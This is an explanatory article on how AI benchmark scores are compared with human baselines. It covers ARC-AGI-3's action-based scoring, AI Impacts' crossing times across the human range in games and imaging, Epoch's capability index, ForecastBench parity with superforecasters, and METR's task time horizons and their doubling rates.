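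Later agents did much better on both scales, but the gap between the scales remained. In 2020 Google DeepMind's Agent57 was the first to beat the tester on all 57 games in the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that agents were still far from superhuman, and that a superhuman agent should learn more efficiently than people as well as outscore them. *GDI* (2021) adopted the world-record scale with a cap of 200% per game.

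Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, then reported an agent that broke 22 world records and averaged more than 9,600% of the tester's score. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan and colleagues reported an agent that broke 24 records and averaged more than 10,000%, or 100 times the tester's score. This agent still fell short of the best human on 33 of the 57 games. It had also trained on a billion frames, or more than six months of continuous play.

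### How ARC-AGI-3 counts human actions

The interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 combine several of these effects in one score. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model's score on a level it completes is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

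The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level on their first try. If an even number of people did so, it is the higher of the two middle counts. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes the curve steeper near human level. Suppose a model completes every level, using four times as many actions as humans in the first year, twice as many in the second and the same number in the third. Its score goes from 6% to 25% to 100%. Without the square, it would go from 25% to 50% to 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that half credit for twice as many actions would be too generous.

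Scores are capped for each level and for the game as a whole. ARC Prize's documentation limits each level to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate a game. (The equation in the foundation's paper limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%.) A game's score cannot exceed the share of levels completed, with later levels weighted more heavily, so it can never exceed 100%. Beating the human baseline on one level can only make up for weaker levels in the same game. In a five-level game, for example, a model that scores 115% on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still get 100% for the game.

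ARC Prize changed these rules after previewing the benchmark. The original baseline was the second-best person on each level, with scores capped at 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median player and the 115% cap because a single lucky run could set the baseline. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point, which would hardly matter today but was about as large as the best model's entire score in March 2026 (0.5%).

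A score of 100% is also more than a typical participant would achieve, because people who failed a level do not count towards its baseline. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only two of the 12 people who tried one game completed it, and only two of 14 completed another. Two successes were enough for ARC Prize to count a game as solvable by humans, as on ARC-AGI-2.

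### Reading the 2026 curve

The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on the semi-private set, 55 games that the company cannot see in advance. In the standard setup, all models get the same simple interface and must write down anything they will need later. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
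|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figure for the standard setup comes from an ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required the adapter. The intermediate scores come from other developers' models. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 0.5%, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 1.5% for that later model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in late July.

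The very low scores in March mean models failed nearly all the levels. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least 4%. A model that scored 0.5% therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, after weighting. It could have completed twice as many and gained only half a percentage point.

Squaring probably explains less of the later rise than the formula suggests. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If so, the standard curve mostly tracks the share of levels that models can work out, with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%.

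That makes equal gains hard to compare. OpenAI's models gained 7.6 points between March and July, and another 7.6 between September and November. If we treat the score as a rough success rate, the first gain multiplied the odds of success by about 42 and the second by 1.4. The 55-point rise in between took less than two months and multiplied the odds by 20. Progress was therefore rapid well before the score rose much. The odds also grew more slowly later, so the ceiling alone cannot explain the slowdown, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

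The setup affected scores at least as much as the scoring rule did. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and condensing old context tripled its scores. The standard setup also changed during the year, when ARC Prize reworded the default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward.

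Many reports in September nevertheless compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made the improvement look much larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's earlier coverage on this point. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to treat all developers alike, and because it believes a general intelligence should manage without special software. The adapted setup also has almost no room left to measure progress. Across different levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one.

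Action counts show differences that the capped score hides. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a reduction of 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the public games. The two figures may cover different games. If they are comparable, the newer model needed about a quarter fewer actions than its predecessor, while its score rose by a tenth of a point. Without the cap, the squared score on a level with exactly those savings would have risen from 429% to 776%.

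Counting actions also leaves out cost, and people were still much cheaper in September. ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each.

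## How long do machines take to go from ordinary to expert level?

The time a steadily improving machine takes to go from an ordinary person's level to an expert's depends on how far apart those levels are, and AI forecasters have long disagreed about that distance. If the gap is small compared with the range of ability below it, machines will be worse than almost everyone for a long time and then overtake almost everyone at once. If it is large, machines will spend years or decades beating some people and losing to others.

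Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (on the site Read the Sequences) that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is small. He reasoned that their brains have the same parts and differ by minor adjustments at most, while a chimpanzee's differs from both far more. The two seem to mark the bottom and top of the scale because we deal only with other people in everyday life. Yudkowsky drew a line of increasing intelligence that started with a mouse and put the idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with plenty of room to their right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

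In a talk excerpted in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom forecast that AI would take many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot. "A few moments later" it would surpass Ed Witten, a leading physicist.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human ability varies widely, with the best people many times better than mediocre ones on many tasks. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and in one year of the Putnam mathematics competition a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The article also responds to the argument that people with similar brains should have similar abilities. Every generation brings new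 harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if brains were hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design. Runners' bodies are nearly identical too, yet the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre ones need.

This reply also weakens the case for a wide range, because it implies that differences among people are weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better machine. AI Impacts accepts this. The time machines have taken to go from ordinary to expert level is more useful evidence.

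### Crossing times in games and images

AI Impacts picked a lower and an upper human level for several tasks and identified when a machine first reached each level. The table also includes poker, from a later project that used the same template.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
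| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | New player, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 |
| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet, naming objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

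The starting date for chess comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a machine at a rating of about 800 in 1957 without giving a source. AI Impacts ended the period 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, higher than any human rating. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would have shortened the period to 40 years, but AI Impacts did not use it, because winning a match does not establish a higher rating. The choice of lower level makes a bigger difference. AI Impacts quotes 1500 as the rating of an average player and 2200 as professional level. Programs gained about 43 points a year over the 49 years, and at that rate they would have gone from average to professional in about 16 years.

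Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki to date beginner level. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but three games are too few to show which was better, so Grace used a second result. That October a newer AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is a lead of 363 Elo points. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. This inference assumes that rating gaps add up across different kinds of opponent, which the chess record gives some reason to doubt.

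The draughts dates are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable because Wikipedia's accounts of the events disagree. The program Chinook drew six games with world champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 and became champion when illness forced Tinsley to withdraw.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, acknowledges that the lower date for StarCraft rests on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The upper date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, some way below the best players. Critics said AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought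 this mostly correct. The crossing might have taken longer under a strict speed limit.

The poker figure depends on an unusually high upper level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* ends the crossing in 2015 with Cepheus, a program that no opponent can expect to beat in the long run. Polaris, which researchers at the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. If that win had been the upper level, the crossing would have taken about a decade.

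ImageNet is an exception, because machines went from the untrained to the trained human level in only about three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases the untrained level on five people, the researchers and a few of their friends. With five guesses per image, they got between 11% and 26% of the images wrong, and the median was 19%. The trained level comes from one person, who got 5.1% wrong after practising on several hundred images. A program with a 15.3% error rate passed the untrained level in 2012, and one with a 4.5% error rate passed the trained level in 2015. If the best of the five had set the untrained level, the 2012 program would not have reached it, and the crossing would have been even shorter.

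*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as the error rate of an average human. It puts beginners at about twice that rate and calls a program superhuman when it makes half as many errors as the average human. On those definitions, programs reached average level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017. The other account treats the 5.1%, which is one annotator's score, as the top of the human range.

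The medical result is the hardest to reconcile with the narrow view, because the first program was already close to expert level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs that look for this disease in photographs of the eye with an average of 14 eye specialists. The specialists caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88% but cleared only 84%. Google's program of late 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about as good as the specialists overall. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, but the dates given are 20 years apart. The programs were not all tested on the same images, so the exact gain is uncertain.

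A crossing time depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the human range, so 49 years in chess could mean a wide range or slow progress. Comparing the crossing time with how long machines took to reach the range helps separate the two. The first complete chess and StarCraft programs could already match a beginner, and draughts programs took about five years to do so. In image recognition, machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and another three to match a trained one. This makes sense if playing chess like a beginner is easy for a machine, while seeing as well as an ordinary person, which people find effortless, is hard. The games are therefore evidence for a wide human range and ImageNet for a narrow one. AI Impacts concedes that most of its well-documented cases are board games.

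The two views can also describe the same events from different starting points. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives both timelines for Go. Programs took 20 years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap in the program's favour, to beating a world champion, but only six months to reach that victory from never having beaten a professional. A forecaster who followed only the games against professionals would have seen just the last six months of this progress.

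### Placing people on a scale of AI models

Chess ratings place all players on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that claims about exponential growth in intelligence also need a single scale to use as the vertical axis. For language models, researchers have to construct that scale from test scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out in a paper known as the "Rosetta Stone". Each model gets a number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets two numbers, one for its difficulty, D, and one for how steeply scores rise with capability, s. The expected result is

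score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve from chess with a benchmark in place of the opponent, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them. But the zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's capability of 2.54 means little by itself.

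The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human reference points to the scale by treating each group of people as another model and entering the group's published test scores.

| Group | Capability | When frontier models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly, as of early 2026 |
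| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.54 and a steepness of 1, the formula gives scores of 12% for the average human, 27% for the generalist, 50% for the expert and 88% for the top performer. The expert is halfway between the average human and the top performer, 1.99 units from each.

The forecast extends a straight line through the three best models at each date, and the table is enough to approximate it. Models covered the 1.99 units from average human to expert in about two and a half years, or 0.8 units a year. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81 in August 2025, 1.72 units below the top performer. At 0.8 units a year, models would close that gap in a little over two years, in October 2027. The Lab's 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. On this scale, going from average human to top performer would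 take about five years, which is a tenth of the time it took in chess but much longer than the few moments Bostrom described. The straight line assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of ability, which is open to dispute.

The interval is much too narrow given how little is known about the people. Only two scores determine the top performer's position: a champion's 90% on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, and an olympiad gold medallist's 90% on MATH. The medallist answered problems of every level, but the Lab recorded the score as if it came from the hardest level alone, where a person would normally do worse. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, lowering a score from 90% to 80% lowers the estimated capability by 0.81 units. If both scores were ten points too high, correcting them would lower the top performer's position by that amount and make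 the forecast date a year earlier.

The other tiers have similar problems. Two of the three scores behind the domain expert come from GPQA Diamond, and the third is an estimate for MMLU. One of the two committee results is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, not a test score. The skilled generalist's four scores include the artificially low 21.9% on GPQA Diamond.

Experts also rank above average people only because the Lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks. With all the benchmarks included, models would have overtaken experts before they overtook ordinary people. The method measures a task's difficulty by how badly AI systems do on it, so a crowd worker who does well on a puzzle that models fail gets credit for a very hard task. But when researchers at the Lab kept all 38 benchmarks and filled the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above average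 people, though average people still ranked too high. As the Lab acknowledges, the dates in the table hold only for technical and scientific questions.

By December 2026 the line puts the best models at about 3.9. On a test with a steepness of 1 where top performers score 90%, they should score only about 82%. That is too low for mathematics. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August language models were solving important open problems. These are far harder than the competition questions the gold medallist answered. Other extrapolations from this period have also turned out too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked March 2025 figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 and found that AI had exceeded them. October 2027 now looks late for mathematics. It may also be late for the average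 of all technical skills, but that depends on fields where nobody has carefully tested the best people.

### From the public to superforecasters

Predicting world events is a skill with better human data. In the ForecastBench benchmark, forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot have been in a model's training data. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, where a market or crowd has already estimated the probability, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The basic measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

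The benchmark has two human reference points, the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy. Models passed the public first. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecaster fell from second, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd in the year to October 2025. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

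In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, estimated when models would match superforecasters. The best model was 0.017 Brier points behind, and models had gained 0.015 points in the previous year, so a linear extrapolation gave parity in November 2026. Separate extrapolations gave June for data questions and August for market questions. Models matched the superforecasters on data questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity overall. The extrapolations had again predicted parity slightly too late, though July was well within the stated interval of January 2026 to November 2027. Models had taken less than two years to go from the public's level to the superforecasters'.

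"Parity" here means that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. That is easier to achieve with few questions, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that in August a system from the company Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions, against the superforecasters' 75.6, on a rescaled index where 100 is perfect. Cassi and the superforecasters had answered different questions, so the index adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's error on each question from the forecaster's.

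The human score on that index had been 80.3 in April and was different by August, although the superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024 and had not changed them since. The index also adds the market's average error across all the questions to everyone's result, and that average had risen. Comparing Cassi's August score with the human score published in April would have made the system seem almost four points behind.

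Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are old, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, while those in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection about teamwork is reasonable, since teams do better than individuals. A reader of the Institute's 2025 post complained of the opposite bias, because the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Both complaints can be right, because the median of 39 separate forecasts is probably better than a typical superforecaster's forecast and worse than the forecast of a team that confers.

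More recent human forecasts come from Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs regular contests between its professionals and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it doesn't show which team was better. But four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot, so machines had caught up with the professional team but not with its best members.

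Results also depend on which AI systems are tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus chart from May 2026 that showed AI still far below the professionals, but the chart included only general models without special forecasting software. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year.

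### Does learning from people stop at the human level?

Some forecasters have expected progress to slow once models catch up with experts, because language models learn mainly from human-written text. A system that only imitates people gets no reward for surpassing them. If this is right, the straight lines above should bend soon after they reach the expert level. The forecaster de Neufville had a similar doubt in 2025, when language models did not seem good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but dropped it in 2026 because of the new results in mathematics.

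Even a model that only imitates people can outperform the individuals it learned from by combining what they know, just as a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single voter. This can make the model better than most experts, but it gives no reason to expect discoveries that nobody in the training data was close to making.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, does not depend on human examples. The system tries something, a program checks the result, and whatever worked becomes more likely next time. In self-play, the system's opponent is a copy of itself. Grace reports that a version of AlphaGo that learned only through self-play won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. In chess, AI Impacts' figures show no slowdown at the human level. The top program's rating rose about 43 points a year until it reached the best human rating, and about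 47 points a year over the following 14 years. Most of those chess programs never learned by imitation, so their record shows only that the human level is not a natural barrier.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Games have a winner and a computer can check a proof, so the argument from human data has already failed in those areas. It is stronger where people decide which answers are correct. In the study of eye disease, the correct diagnosis was whatever a group of specialists agreed on, so no program could score better than that group, even if its diagnoses were more accurate.

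Forecasting questions have objective answers, but those may take months to arrive, and in the meantime most systems rely on human opinion. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price of each question. According to Dominus, the benchmark's own baseline models score 68.1 on the index with that price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. Repeating the price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, did not do significantly better than the price by that test either.

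The recent levelling of bots and professionals could be a real stall caused by dependence on the same crowd, or the contest could just be too noisy to separate similar scores. Scores on the test can still improve, since the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters' median is not a ceiling. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would at least remove the two-year gap between the human and machine forecasts.

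## What does the curve show when human working time is the unit?

The best forecasting bots now match the professionals, so comparing them can show little further progress. METR avoids this problem by recording how long professionals need for each task, then finding the task length at which a model begins to fail more often than it succeeds. That length is the model's time horizon, and it has no upper limit as long as METR can find longer tasks.

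### From stopwatch to time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

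METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed their attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, found by multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If three people finish in one, two and nine hours, the ordinary average is four hours and the geometric mean is 2.6, so one slow worker has less influence. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

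Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task allows partial credit, the pass mark represents human performance. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. This is the same logistic curve as in chess, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

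Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average over very different tasks. When GPT-5's horizon was estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand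 people could do them at once.

Measuring tasks by time ignores how rare the necessary skill is. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host pointed out that a simple differential equation may take no longer for people who can solve one than multiplying two two-digit numbers takes for people who can multiply, yet the equation seems harder. Rein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Other tests already measure whether a model can do what few people can, and models that did well on them still failed at simple errands. He hopes time captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

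The reference point is therefore a different person for each task, someone who could plausibly do it for a living. Rein thought we would learn little from timing random people, since they don't do this work.

### From seven months to three and a half

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Horizons measured at 80% reliability were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

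In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The table shows how long the horizon took to double on the old and new task sets, depending on which models are included.

| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
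| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 5.4 months to 4.3, although the models had not changed. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

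Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's next update on 20 November. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months over the old and new tasks together, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. (The update also includes some tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse.)

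The headline figures of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't by themselves show steady acceleration. The latest figure is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023, but longer than January's figure of 2.9 months for models since 2024.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, however, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

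An estimate this close to the length of the longest tasks depends on a few results. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Better results can even lower the horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and when METR counted all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% only at much longer tasks.

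On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Researchers can't locate the 50% point without tasks that the model fails, so they can set only a lower bound for a model that passes most of the longest tasks. METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

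Human data were just as sparse for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert set the length of 29% of tasks in the whole set. Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are estimates.

The human time required is probably a large part of the reason. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. At that rate, 30 week-long tasks would take 4,800 working hours, almost twice the human effort behind the original paper, and some of those attempts would fail. The chart now often compares models with an estimate of how long people would take, not a measured time.

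### Contractors and maintainers

Even a carefully measured time depends on who was timed. METR's baseliners get the same instructions as the model and have never seen the project before. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that its times probably overstate how long someone who knows the work would need.

Kwa and colleagues checked how much the choice of human reference point matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

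If the same ratio between contractor and maintainer times held for longer work, a horizon of 40 contractor hours would be 2.2 to 8 maintainer hours. Contractors are the fairer comparison for a model that is also new to the code, but an employer with maintainers needs to know how much of their time the model would save. The ratio comes from a few tasks on one organisation's code, so it could be quite different elsewhere.

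### A faster worker delays every date but doesn't change the slope

Suppose an expert is always ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, so a task that takes a baseliner 40 hours takes the expert four. Every model's horizon is then a tenth as long in expert time, but it still doubles whenever the baseliner horizon doubles. On METR's usual chart, which has a logarithmic axis, the line moves down but keeps the same slope.

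The lower line is a factor of ten below the upper one, so it reaches any milestone about 3.3 doublings later (log2(10) ≈ 3.3). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of 12 months. With the original doubling time of seven months, it would have been almost two years, so the choice of worker shifts the dates less when progress is fast. The 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers corresponds to a delay of 8 to 15 months at the current pace.

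The slope does change if the expert's advantage depends on the length of the task. Suppose expert time rises as the 0.8 power of baseliner time. Doubling baseliner time then multiplies expert time by only 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the baseliner horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the expert horizon doubles every 3.6 / 0.8 = 4.5 months.

Each row of the table starts from a model with a 40-hour horizon in baseliner time. In the last row, the expert and the baseliner are equally fast on a one-minute task, which makes the expert 2.3 times as fast on a one-hour task and 4.7 times as fast on a 40-hour task.

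| Whose time | Horizon now | Doubling time | Until a work-month (167 hours) | Until a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| Expert, always ten times as fast | 4 hours | 3.6 months | 19 months | 32 months |
| Expert whose advantage grows | 8.4 hours | 4.5 months | 19 months | 36 months |

The two experts give the same date for a work-month, but only by coincidence. The fixed advantage delays every milestone by 12 months, while the growing one delays the first by 12 months and the second by 15, and would delay each later one by more. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

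Experts' advantage may grow or shrink as tasks get longer. Someone who knows which approach will work might save the most time on long tasks, where a wrong turn can waste days. But much of a maintainer's advantage comes from already knowing the code, and learning it takes a newcomer roughly the same time whether the job is large or small. If a contractor needs two hours to learn the code, a ten-minute fix takes them 13 times as long as it takes the maintainer, and a ten-hour job only 1.2 times as long. A horizon measured in maintainer time would then start out much shorter than one measured in contractor time, but it would double faster and end up nearly as long.

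Kwa and colleagues may have found a case of this. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, the horizon for models from the same period doubled every 143 days. The benchmark's human times are estimates for engineers who know the code, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may understate contractors' times most on the easier problems.

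Maintainer time would have to rise roughly as the square of contractor time to explain the whole difference. A problem that took contractors four times as long as another would then take maintainers about 16 times as long. This seems too extreme, so other factors, such as the choice of problems, probably contribute. Still, the comparison shows that doubling times can differ by a factor of two between two reasonable sets of human times.

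### How wrong could the human times be?

METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Random errors largely cancel out over many tasks, but they matter at the top of the range because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR's rough correction lowers the latest models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction is possible.

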